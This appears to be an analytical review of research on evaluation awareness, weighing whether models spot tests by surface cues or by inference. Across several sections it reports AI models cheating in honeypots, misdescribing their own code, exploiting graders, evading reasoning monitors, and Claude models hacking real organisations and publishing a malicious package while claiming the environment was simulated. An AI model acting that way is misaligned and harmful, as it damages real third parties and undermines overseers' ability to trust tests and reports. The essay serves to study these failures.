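Here *N* is the number of prompts, *Tᵢⱼ* is the number of answers that moved from class *i* to class *j*, and *wᵢⱼ* is a weight for how desirable the move is, such as +1 for a move from deceptive to honest or to refusal and −1 for a move from honest to deceptive. The 0.3 is the average relative rise in probe score. It is the same for every model, so AE only rescales the change in behaviour and does not measure how aware a particular model is. The researchers infer from the scores of the two GPT-OSS models, 0.09 and 0.75, that evaluation awareness grows with size, but the scores show only that the larger model's answers changed more.

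### Telling a model that it is deployed

Models do not judge whether they are deployed solely from what they are told. Baek and colleagues told models that they were helping a real user and that the conversation was "not a test or benchmark". The models still classed 15% to 55% of these interactions as evaluations, and did so more often when the text was in the style of an AI researcher. The rate was similar or higher with no system prompt.

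Baek and colleagues treat any rate far above zero as a sign that the models did not believe the statement that the conversation was not a test. But the statement was false, because every prompt in the experiment was synthetic and used to test a model. A model that reasons carefully should give such a statement little weight, since anyone running a test can write it and real users rarely begin a conversation by saying it is not a test. A model that relies on surface cues could also ignore the statement if the rest of the prompt contained enough familiar markers. The high rates are therefore consistent with both careful reasoning and cue-matching.

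A second experiment shows more clearly how models used the style of the text. Under the same deployment statement, it compared three models in two versions, an "instruct" version that answers directly and a "thinking" version that reasons first. Each model saw 120 prompts in the researcher style and 120 in the ordinary style. The table shows how often the models said the interaction was an evaluation.

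| Model | Researcher style | Ordinary style | Difference between styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B instruct | 18.3% | 5.0% | 13.3 points |
| Qwen3-80B thinking | 57.5% | 27.5% | 30.0 points |
| Qwen3-235B instruct | 59.2% | 20.0% | 39.2 points |
| Qwen3-235B thinking | 63.6% | 34.5% | 29.1 points |
| Kimi-K2 instruct | 78.3% | 21.7% | 56.6 points |
| Kimi-K2 thinking | 95.8% | 60.5% | 35.3 points |

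The thinking versions suspected an evaluation more often in every case. They were therefore right more often, since all the prompts were tests, but a general bias towards saying "evaluation" would give the same result. If reasoning made models rely less on style, the difference between the styles should shrink. It shrank in Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 but more than doubled in Qwen3-80B. Part of the reduction in Kimi-K2 may be a ceiling effect, because its rate for researcher-style prompts could hardly rise further.

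The explanations are more suggestive than the rates. When the two versions of a model disagreed, their explanations usually mentioned the same surface features but interpreted them differently. One prompt described a warehouse problem in technical language. The instruct version of Qwen3-80B took the terminology as a sign of real operational work. The thinking version also described the problem as realistic, but it concluded that somebody had written the prompt to test a model, because the prompt lacked the warehouse's size, its order volumes and any concrete constraints.

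This reasoning fits the inference reading, because the thinking version considered what a person with this problem would have included. But a list of markers could also contain "technical but without numbers", and the model may have written its explanation to fit an answer it had already reached. The example does show that two versions of a model can draw opposite conclusions from the same surface feature, so knowing which features a model mentions is not enough to tell how it uses them.

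### Telling a model that it is in a test

A model can learn from a plain announcement that it is in a test, without noticing anything artificial. In the short study *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the start of a honeypot environment in which models could take a forbidden shortcut. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, still cheated in 53%, down from 57%.

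Fable 5.1 can presumably understand the sentence as well as Fable 5.2, so the two models probably differ in how a belief about being tested affects their behaviour, not in whether they can form that belief. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the test signal detects. It does suggest that the environment alone had not fully triggered Fable 5.2's caution, even though it was a honeypot. But this may not be typical, because peralice chose an environment in which the model was known to cheat. In almost every other environment in the benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 0% of the time.

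The added line may also work as an instruction, since telling a model that a benchmark "measures agent behaviour" may imply that the shortcut is unwelcome. To separate this effect from that of a belief about being tested, one could compare a line that states the rule without mentioning a benchmark with a line that announces a benchmark of speed. If only the first reduced cheating, the belief about testing would matter little.

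The post's author originally called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid" in the title, but later changed it, wrote that they were no longer quite so sure, and referred readers to a comment by Tim Hua, who led the Wood Labs study. The doubt is reasonable, because a strong response to an announcement doesn't show that a model suspects a test when none is announced. The author also calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the added line was the most telling of several changes from an earlier experiment.

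Other observations in the post make Fable 5.2's low cheating rate less reassuring. In some runs that first looked like grader errors, the model had misdescribed its own solution, claiming to use slightly different numbers from those in its code. It also exploited weaknesses in a coding task that weren't designed as honeypots. The author had the impression that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5. If so, it may have improved mainly on shortcuts that resemble known honeypots, which would fit cue matching better than a general inference that somebody is watching.

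Anthropic's own measurements suggest a smaller change between versions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's reviewers used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model internally treated an audit as a test and that this influenced a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2's sister version, and in 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The one-line experiment measures both the direction and the size of the effect, though only in one environment.

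### The same announcement in different words

If a model responds to the meaning of an announcement, its wording, format and language should make little difference. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Before each request, they placed a sentence telling the model it was a helpful assistant, either alone or with one of four notes. The table shows how much each note increased refusals, in percentage points.

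| Note | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text: this is a formal safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |
| A metadata tag naming a red-team safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| An AI safety team logs and reviews the responses | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| Somebody logs the responses to improve the product | +2.5 | +0.4 |

The plain-text announcement increased refusals of harmful requests for every model in every language. The effect therefore did not depend on a particular English phrase. It also did not require written reasoning, which the researchers had turned off in the models that offered it. These results rule out only the simplest form of cue matching. A model that represents "safety evaluation" similarly in all six languages could respond to that concept as a cue without inferring where the request came from.

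The metadata tag had about two thirds of the effect of the plain text. Garg and colleagues describe the two as giving the same information, but the plain text also includes that reviewers are checking whether the model complies with harmful requests and that they record unsafe answers as failures. The tag also stayed in English when the rest of the prompt was in another language. In English, where this makes no difference, the tag increased refusals by an average of 7.5 points and the plain text by about 10.5. The extra content could easily account for the three-point gap, so the comparison is weak evidence that format itself matters.

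The averages also hide large differences between models. In English, the plain text raised refusals by 7 points for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, but the tag had no effect. For Qwen2.5-72B, the tag had a slightly larger effect than the plain text. Sarvam-M may not have understood the tag, or it may have learned to ignore text that looks like configuration.

The two notes about logging allow a cleaner comparison. Neither contains the word "test", "evaluation" or "benchmark", but refusals were 4.6 points higher when the note mentioned a safety team. Garg and colleagues interpret this as the effect of framing the conversation as an evaluation. But AI companies also review real conversations for policy breaches, so a model could believe the safety-team note and still take the user and the request to be real. The increase is better evidence that models refuse more when they expect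 someone to check their conduct than that they refuse more when they think a situation is fake. The words "safety" and "compliance with usage policies" may also have prompted refusals by themselves. A note that mentioned the policies but no review would test this.

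## OpenAI's comparison of a safety test with real Codex use

Hsu and Arnesen's (2026) study for OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared a safety test with real work, whereas an experiment that adds a note to a prompt compares one artificial situation with another. Six models worked as agents on long tasks and had to decide how to respond when they came across something that might matter for safety, such as a warning, a restriction or an obstacle.

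According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test was called "Respecting warnings", and the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Hsu and Arnesen compared the test with real decisions that depended on a similar distinction, so the surrounding tasks could differ. Infobae reports that they describe the matching as approximate. They measured suspicion by whether a model wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated.

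Such remarks appeared in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, depending on the model. The lowest and highest rates in the two settings may come from different models, but for every model the remarks were more than twice as common in the test. All six models also did worse in the test, with success rates 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower than in real use.

The gap runs against the usual worry about tests, as the results of Xiong and colleagues did, but it doesn't depend on rewritten prompts.

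### What the models thought the test measured

Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap to what the models thought the test was for. Overall, 46.1% of runs succeeded. The rate was 61.3% when the model correctly guessed that the test measured respect for warnings, and 22.8% when it guessed that the test measured resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads.

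The two purposes call for opposite responses to the same text. Suppose an agent finds a note in a folder that says not to change the files. The agent should obey the note if it's a genuine warning, but ignore it and get on with the user's task if an attacker planted it. So an agent that suspects an injection test will ignore the note and fail a test of whether it respects warnings, even though it's trying to be safe.

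By a rough calculation, guessing the purpose correctly in every run would close between just under half and all of the gap, assuming that each model contributed equally and that the guess caused the difference in success. If the models had guessed the purpose correctly in every run and success had risen to 61.3%, the overall rate would have been 15.2 points higher. The average gap across the six models must be between 14.7 and 32.9 points, because the individual gaps range from 10.2 to 37.4.

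Guessing the purpose might not have caused all of the difference, because a clearly worded warning would make the purpose easier to guess and the warning easier to obey. Hsu and Arnesen tested for a causal effect by changing what they told agents. Telling agents that they were being evaluated didn't change performance significantly, but naming the objective changed it substantially, with correct and incorrect objectives moving it in opposite directions.

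However, naming a test's objective may also act as an instruction, because an agent that learns the test measures respect for warnings also learns that it should respect them.

The plain announcement's lack of effect is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models already voiced suspicion in most test runs and so had often worked out what it said. A similar line did make Claude Fable 5.2 cheat less in the honeypot environment that peralice used, but that line also hinted at an objective.

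Other models also behave differently depending on what they think a test measures. Qwen3-32B complied more often when it described its situation as a test of ability, by 24 to 46 points under every steering condition that Zhuang and Aranguri tried. A single signal running from "real" to "test" would therefore predict behaviour poorly, even if it were perfectly accurate.

Models can often identify a test's purpose when asked. In Needham's 2025 study, The Decoder reports, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the purpose 84% of the time without being told it was seeing an evaluation. With open-ended questions, it did so only about half the time. An agent in the middle of a task isn't asked, and it may settle on whichever kind of test the scene most resembles. Instructions inside a file look a lot like a prompt injection, so the models' wrong guesses could come from matching cues even if the models presented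 them as reasoning.

### A test can differ from deployment without being noticed

*A Framework for Eval Awareness* offers a competing explanation for such gaps. A model may believe a test is real and still act differently in deployment because the test doesn't model the deployment setting accurately. Its example is a model that designs a company's security system in a realistic test and is then deployed in a different kind of security role.

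In the Codex comparison, a model could well do worse in the test than in real use even if it didn't suspect it was being tested. In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI explains that it builds fixed tests around known failures, in environments designed to elicit them. The warnings in such a test may be harder to interpret than those a programmer typically leaves in a project, or obeying them may interfere more with the task.

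Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often voiced an incorrect objective. A difference in difficulty wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, though with only six models, one or two could create it. A more direct check would compare test runs and real sessions in which the model voiced no suspicion. Even the most suspicious model gave no sign of suspicion in about 16% of its test runs. If success in such runs was still much lower than in the real sessions, the mismatch between the tasks would explain much of the gap.

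The test is still useful for comparing models, because those that scored better on it also tended to do better in real use. OpenAI describes the gap as a finding about models with high rates of "metagaming", a term used in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), which studies reasoning that shows models' awareness of their own situation. The gap may be smaller, or absent, in models that rarely think about tests.

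### Real work taken for a test

Models voiced suspicion in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. These false alarms are more useful than correct detections for deciding between the two readings, because something other than the presence of a test must have triggered them.

These rates come from real situations chosen to resemble the test, so they probably overstate how often models are suspicious in ordinary Codex sessions. Each situation involved a decision like the one in the test, and a model that has encountered many planted obstacles may treat a genuine warning as planted too. But all the real cases involved such a decision, and models voiced no suspicion in the large majority of them, so this similarity can't explain why a model suspected one session and not another.

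There are several plausible explanations for that difference, and the percentages can't decide between them:

- Programmers fill their projects with dummy accounts, placeholder names and invented data for testing their own software. If the flagged sessions mostly contained such material, this would favour the cue-matching reading.
- Real tools sometimes fail or return contradictory results. Suspicion that followed such contradictions would be easier to explain as inference, because the model would have had some evidence that the environment was staged.
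- Some users may have been testing Codex themselves, for instance to decide whether their company should buy it. The logs would count these sessions as real use, but the model would have been right.

One would have to sort the flagged sessions by these properties and compare them with unflagged sessions from similar projects. It would also help to know whether the agents followed warnings less often in the flagged sessions, because someone may lose data if an agent mistakes a real warning for a planted injection and ignores it.

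When tests are rare, even a modest false alarm rate can make most suspicions wrong. Suppose a model voices suspicion in 70% of tests and 10% of real sessions, and that 1% of sessions are tests. In 10,000 sessions, it would correctly suspect 70 tests and wrongly suspect 990 real sessions, so about 93% of its suspicions would be mistaken. A good reasoner that knew tests were this rare would require stronger evidence before suspecting one.

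Even a good reasoner could make this mistake if nearly all the warnings it encountered in training were in constructed environments, because it would be reasoning correctly from an unrepresentative sample.

Models in Needham's earlier study also tended to mistake real use for a test. The Decoder notes that this bias was no smaller in newer generations, and it was strongest in models built for open-ended reasoning. But those models were answering a direct question about testing. The Codex agents made their remarks while working on somebody's code, which makes the remarks better evidence that models make this mistake in ordinary use.

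### What voiced suspicion leaves out

A count of remarks in written reasoning misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no voiced awareness of being tested in most of the open models it surveyed, in scenarios where agents could misbehave. Removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated it even in capable models. Models can therefore voice suspicion at different rates because their instructions differ, so a comparison between a test and real use is cleanest when both use the same system prompt.

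The same work concludes that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the scenario was realistic. If this also holds for Codex, a strange request from a real user could raise suspicion even when the files and tools are genuine. That suspicion might come from inference about whether anyone would really ask for such a thing, or simply from the request's resemblance to unusual tasks in tests.

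Developers doubt that they detect every case of evaluation awareness. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that models may be aware of tests more consistently than researchers believe. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, and says that in some tests the newer model was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. If models can keep suspicions of a test out of their written reasoning, the true rates could be higher in both tests and real use, and it is unknown how often they silently mistake real use for a test.

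### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI has also tried to make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, take real conversations with an earlier model and remove details that identify users. They keep the earlier messages fixed and have the new model write the next reply. They count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs, which gives a forecast they can check after release.

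The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the study used about 1.3 million conversations and four models from the GPT-5 series. When a problem became significantly more or less common from one model to another, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at data from real use, so they could not adjust the forecasts to fit that data.

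The accuracy of the forecasts suggests that models behave similarly in the simulation and in deployment. It's weaker evidence that the improvement comes from lower evaluation awareness, because real conversations also contain the requests users make. They should therefore give better forecasts than difficult, hand-picked questions even for a model that never noticed it was being tested.

When the researchers asked a model whether it was in a test, it recognised standard safety tests 98.9% to 100% of the time. That rate alone is weak evidence of skill, because a model that answered "test" to everything would score 100%. OpenAI describes standard evaluations as a mix of synthetic prompts, manually written ones, and real prompts chosen because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. If the tests in this comparison included many real prompts, the model must have recognised those by their extreme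 content, since they were not invented.

According to The Decoder, the model doesn't realise that the simulated conversations are a test. For plain chat, this follows almost entirely from the design, because the model reads the same text it would have read in deployment, apart from the missing personal details. Any detector that uses only the text must give the same answer in both cases, whether it matches cues or infers where the text came from, so this result can't favour either explanation. But the method makes it easy to study false alarms, because a model that suspects a test in one of these conversations would probably have suspected one in real use too.

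Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because a new model may run a command that the original model never ran, so there is no recorded result to return. OpenAI has a separate language model write the result, using a snapshot of the code and the recorded tool calls and responses. It warns that inconsistencies in these results can reveal that the environment is artificial and change the model's behaviour, even though the task came from a real user.

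Suppose an agent changes a file, opens it again and finds the old contents. Both results can look normal, with no placeholder names or unusual formatting. The agent can notice the problem only if it remembers its change and knows that a saved file should keep it, so inference explains noticing it better than a reaction to layout does.

OpenAI also reports that more capable models are better at spotting synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. It is less clear whether these clues are surface signs. Synthetic data may have a recognisable style, and a model could identify a designed obstacle either by reasoning about why someone would put it there or by its resemblance to earlier tests. OpenAI gives no figures for how often each of these clues leads a model to recognise a simulation.

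OpenAI adds that environments which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. This could be because newer models know more about real systems and so notice more contradictions, or because they have trained in more simulated environments and learned what those tend to look like. A kind of contradiction that never occurred in those environments would help distinguish these explanations, since a model could recognise it only by knowing how the real system works.

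Even this kind of knowledge can lead to false alarms. A real server may return an old copy of a file, or another program may undo the agent's change. An agent that takes every contradiction as proof of a simulation, without first checking whether an ordinary fault could explain it, has only learned one more cue.

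## Real systems and real dates judged to be staged

A language model can also judge ordinary facts to be staged if they are newer than its training data. Developers release a model months after that data ends, and people use it for a year or more, so its inputs often include dates, products and events that are missing from the data. Some models have treated these as signs that the situation was made up.

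### Gemini 3 Pro and the year 2025

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a day before its release. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the model would not accept that the year was 2025 and called the articles and screenshots he offered as proof fabricated. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model, whose training data ran only through 2024, accused him of trickery and gaslighting.

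Karpathy had left the model's search tool off. Once the tool was on, the model accepted the date and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes the model's description of itself as suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock".

Search didn't always remove the suspicion. In February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro several questions about current affairs and read the reasoning it displayed while it searched. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model gave the right name, but its reasoning treated news reports from 2026 as possible satire or an alternate reality. It also treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real models, as speculation about the future. When asked about the vice president hosting a talk show from the White House, the model concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that somebody was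 testing how it handled future scenarios. It counted the true date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of this.

A model that weighs evidence should trust a search result more than a user's screenshot, which the user can easily forge. The exchange with Karpathy fits that. But someone who runs a test can also forge search results, so a model that suspects a test may still doubt them. In February, Gemini 3 Pro got the right answers from search but still wasn't convinced that the situation was real.

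Digital Watch attributes the episode to language models' dependence on their training data and connected tools. This explains why the model believed it was still an earlier year, but not why it suspected a test. In the April 2025 forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the previous model, Gemini 2.5, also found a 2025 date odd, but it assumed an ordinary fault, blaming the user's computer clock. When the user questioned this, the model apologised and said that 3 April 2025 was only about a year away.

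A reader of the February exchanges offered the plausible guess that the difference might come from training against prompt injection. Attackers often try to make a model believe strange things about its situation, so a model trained to resist them might distrust surprising facts in general.

This evidence is anecdotal. Users published these exchanges because they were odd, and the February user chose questions likely to provoke the behaviour. The exchanges don't show how often it occurs or how other models respond to the same questions. There also seems to be no published test of whether later Gemini models still do it.

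### When a true date counts as evidence

Bayes' rule shows where the mistake lies. Let *E* be the observation that the date is given as 2026. Then

*P(staged | E) / P(real | E) = [P(staged) / P(real)] × [P(E | staged) / P(E | real)]*.

In 2026, almost every real system gives the date as 2026, so *P(E | real)* is about 1. *P(E | staged)* can't exceed 1, so the date can make staging noticeably more likely only for a model that is wrong about the present. If a model thinks there is a 5% chance that 2026 has arrived, and that 20% of staged environments use a future date, then *P(E | staged)*/*P(E | real)* is 0.20/0.05, and seeing the date quadruples the model's odds of staging.

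On this account, the model reasons correctly from the mistaken assumption that the present is still roughly when its training data ended. A cue-matcher could make the same mistake without reasoning. Any text in the training data that described events after the data was collected had to be a forecast, fiction or an error, so the rule "later dates go with invented events" is almost perfectly reliable within that data. The rule fails once people start to use the model.

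The February reasoning looks partly like inference, since Gemini 3 Pro considered a wrong clock, a request for predictions and a special testing mode as rival explanations. But it gave surprisingly little weight to the simplest explanation, that time had passed since its training. One test would be to tell the model when its training data ended and how long people usually use a model after that. This information should remove most of the suspicion if it came from a mistaken estimate of the current date, but suspicion that came from a learned association between late dates and fiction might well remain.

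### Claude models on the open internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes much more serious errors. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

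Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must find hidden information on another machine. In the prompts, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where they could look. The intended targets were fictional, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the machines connected to the real internet.

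In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and added a seventh run, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked another organisation's systems. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious as these.

| Model | Runs | How it described the real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Real, but part of the exercise | Continued after recognising a real company |
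| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Simulated | Continued until the session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Stopped attacking that company |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Part of the exercise | Continued until it had used up its tokens |

In five of the six runs that Anthropic reported in July, then, the model eventually recognised a real system. Mythos 5 was the exception.

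### Why Mythos 5 decided it was in a simulation

Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Early in the run, it noticed signs that it was on the real internet. It reasoned that publishing the package there would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then convinced itself that it wasn't on the real internet.

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 gave two main reasons for thinking the systems were staged. It did not recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for a website's identity), and the systems gave the year as 2026. Both the authorities and the date were real. Mythos 5 never seriously reconsidered its conclusion and went on to interpret real events as part of the exercise. When automated security scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors. After finding many real internet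 domains, it wrote that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

Other Claude models reasoned about the date in a similar way. The research model suggested that the whole evaluation might be running in a sealed replica of the internet set in the future. In one of Anthropic's later simulated tests, a model noted that the environment gave the date as August 2026. It assumed the real year was 2025 and argued that real certificates would therefore have dates from 2025.

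An unfamiliar certificate authority is better evidence of a staged environment than the date is. Closed networks sometimes route traffic through a proxy that issues its own certificates, and an outsider wouldn't recognise the issuer. A model can check whether an authority is genuine, but Mythos 5 never tested its surroundings systematically. The research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, compared an authority's digital fingerprint with the publicly known one, found an exact match, and correctly counted this as evidence that the internet was real.

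Mythos 5 also explained away each realistic detail separately. A good enough simulation could contain any one of them, so no single detail could prove it wrong, but together they should have lowered its confidence. Suppose a certain detail always appears on the real internet and appears in a well-built simulation 80% of the time. Ten such details, if independent, multiply the odds of a simulation by 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A model that began 95% sure it was in a simulation should then be only about 67% sure. The real details aren't independent, because a designer who includes one will probably include others. But the run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so Mythos 5 had far more than ten details to consider.

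### The same evidence in and out of context

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It had treated 72% of the results as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real.

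If the tool results had been full of artificiality cues, the separate copies should have noticed them too. This counts against simple cue matching, in which each result looked fake by itself. Something else in the context must have led Mythos 5 to judge the results fake, such as the prompt, the fictional scenario or its own earlier conclusion. However, the gap between 79% and 1% overstates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model only volunteered its views. Unlike the copies, the original had also read that it was in a simulation, which was a legitimate reason to expect one.

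Anthropic then paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. By action 250, the share was about 15%. It fell almost to zero after the first compaction, when a summary replaced the earlier part of the overlong transcript, and rose to about 40% after the second.

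Compaction adds no evidence about the outside world, so the jump suggests that the model's answers depended heavily on its own earlier text. That text could sway another model too. When Anthropic ran the transcript through a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

### Did the belief guide the action?

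In another experiment, Anthropic edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw just before it committed to its plan. When Anthropic added signs of a real system, the share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Its stated judgement responded to evidence, as the inference reading predicts. But it still acted outside its intended environment about 45% of the time, whether the added evidence suggested a real system or a fake one.

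Only an unambiguous statement changed this. When Anthropic added a line saying the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

These results suggest a third reading, that Mythos 5 may have concluded its situation was simulated because that conclusion allowed it to continue. If so, it used the certificates and the date only to justify the conclusion, and they reveal little about what its test signal is computed from.

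Its answers under questioning partly support this. When it admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was going ahead. It withdrew the admission and insisted that the environment was simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less without any new evidence when asked why it was proceeding. It also admitted possible harm about twice as often when told that its answer was a private note (27% against 13%).

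Mythos 5 was also less likely to stop the more turns it had taken since its last instruction. It stopped 90% of the time when the latest message was a reminder to stay within the exercise, 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder, and never without a reminder.

Anthropic looked for signs of hidden doubt with a method that turns a model's activations into written descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the descriptions indicated that something was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the method sometimes produces false descriptions. A description such as "the network is real" might also reflect the content of a tool result rather than the model's view of its situation.

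### Recognising a real system

All four Opus 4.7 runs involved the same real company, which had nearly the same name as the fictional target. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model wrote that it had found a real website and real users. When asked at different points, the model said the company was real 89% of the time, but also said it had authorisation 75% of the time. On average, it gave a 47% chance that the organisers had an arrangement with a real company, a 27% chance that the target was built for the exercise, and a 25% chance that the target was an unrelated company.

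So Opus 4.7 had mostly stopped believing that its target was made up, but it still believed it was in an exercise. The date in these runs was also 2026, so a date after the end of training doesn't always lead a Claude model to conclude that its environment is simulated, although Opus 4.7 may have reacted differently because it was trained differently.

Anthropic edited this transcript as well. The table shows how often Opus 4.7 then acted against the real company. Even reading the company's public pages counts as acting against it.

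| Added to the transcript | Acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record for a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that forbade access | 23% |
| A note from the operator that forbade access | 0% |

More evidence that the business was real made almost no difference to the model's behaviour, as expected if the model already believed it was real. Its behaviour depended much more on whether it thought it had permission, but in replays its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time.

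The research model examined its situation much more thoroughly, using about 50,000 tokens to consider whether the internet it could reach was real after its assigned target shut down. The matching fingerprint suggested it was. But some replies seemed to arrive too quickly for a real connection, and a well-known public data store was missing. The model concluded it was in a replica of the whole internet.

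The model timed a reply and compared it with how long a real connection should take, which is closer to inference than to reacting to layout or names. It still wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, and it seems to have judged the evidence one-sidedly. In its reasoning, it counted 31% of its observations as signs of a real system and 38% as signs of a simulated one. A separate copy that saw the observations one at a time counted 66% as signs of a real system. The model usually repeated this mistake when Anthropic replayed this part of the run, concluding that it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

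Much later, the research model realised that a machine it had broken into was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. It recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign, because the research model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop on its own.

In the September experiments, Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, and the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of backing off in each further ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach an even chance of doing so. Anthropic points out that the chances may not be independent, in which case the model might continue indefinitely.

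Replacing the company's name with a fictional one reduced the rate to 0%, so the evidence did matter. When Anthropic wrote into the model's reasoning that the situation was real, the rate rose to 100%. The model could evidently act on the belief that a system was real, but it rarely became confident enough of this by itself.

Five recognitions in six runs are therefore weak evidence of how reliably Claude models tell real systems from staged ones. Four of the five came from one model facing the same company, and the fifth led to a response that the model seldom repeated. The early Opus 4.6 failed differently in the seventh run. It never called its surroundings simulated, but 87% of its reasoning passages described its targets as part of the exercise, and only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody unrelated.

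### Was the belief reasonable?

In July, Anthropic wrote that the false prompt had led its models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real environments were simulations. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also noted that designers of cyber exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that a model has left the exercise. But it already thought that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have.

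Anthropic largely withdrew this view in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. It now thought that the reasoning of Mythos 5 and the research model favoured the view that the situation was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

The earlier view still seems right about the start of the run. The people running the exercise had wrongly told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, and from that premise it was valid to conclude that anything resembling the internet was simulated. That belief became harder to defend as the run went on, because Mythos 5 spent much of its time trying to open accounts with outside services and even looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one of them, steps that few designers would build into an exercise.

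The false prompt also makes the incident a poor test of whether unfamiliar facts alone can make a model suspect staging. Mythos 5 had already read that everything was simulated, so the date and certificates may only have confirmed it. Karpathy's exchange with Gemini 3 Pro is a better test because, as far as the news accounts show, it included no such instruction, though it is only an anecdote.

Anthropic suggests that training may have contributed. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards concluding that they are in one when uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation. It was right about the simulation each time. But this reasoning became less common as training progressed, so training doesn't seem to have steadily rewarded it.

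Anthropic also built simulated versions of the exercise and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so these results can't show whether they would make the same mistake on the real internet.

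Other researchers can check part of this account. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript with its September assessment, so anyone can read the model's reasoning about the date and the certificates in context. It has not released the transcripts of the other runs, and said in July that it was withholding them to protect the affected organisations. Researchers would also need access to the models to repeat the experiments that replay a run.

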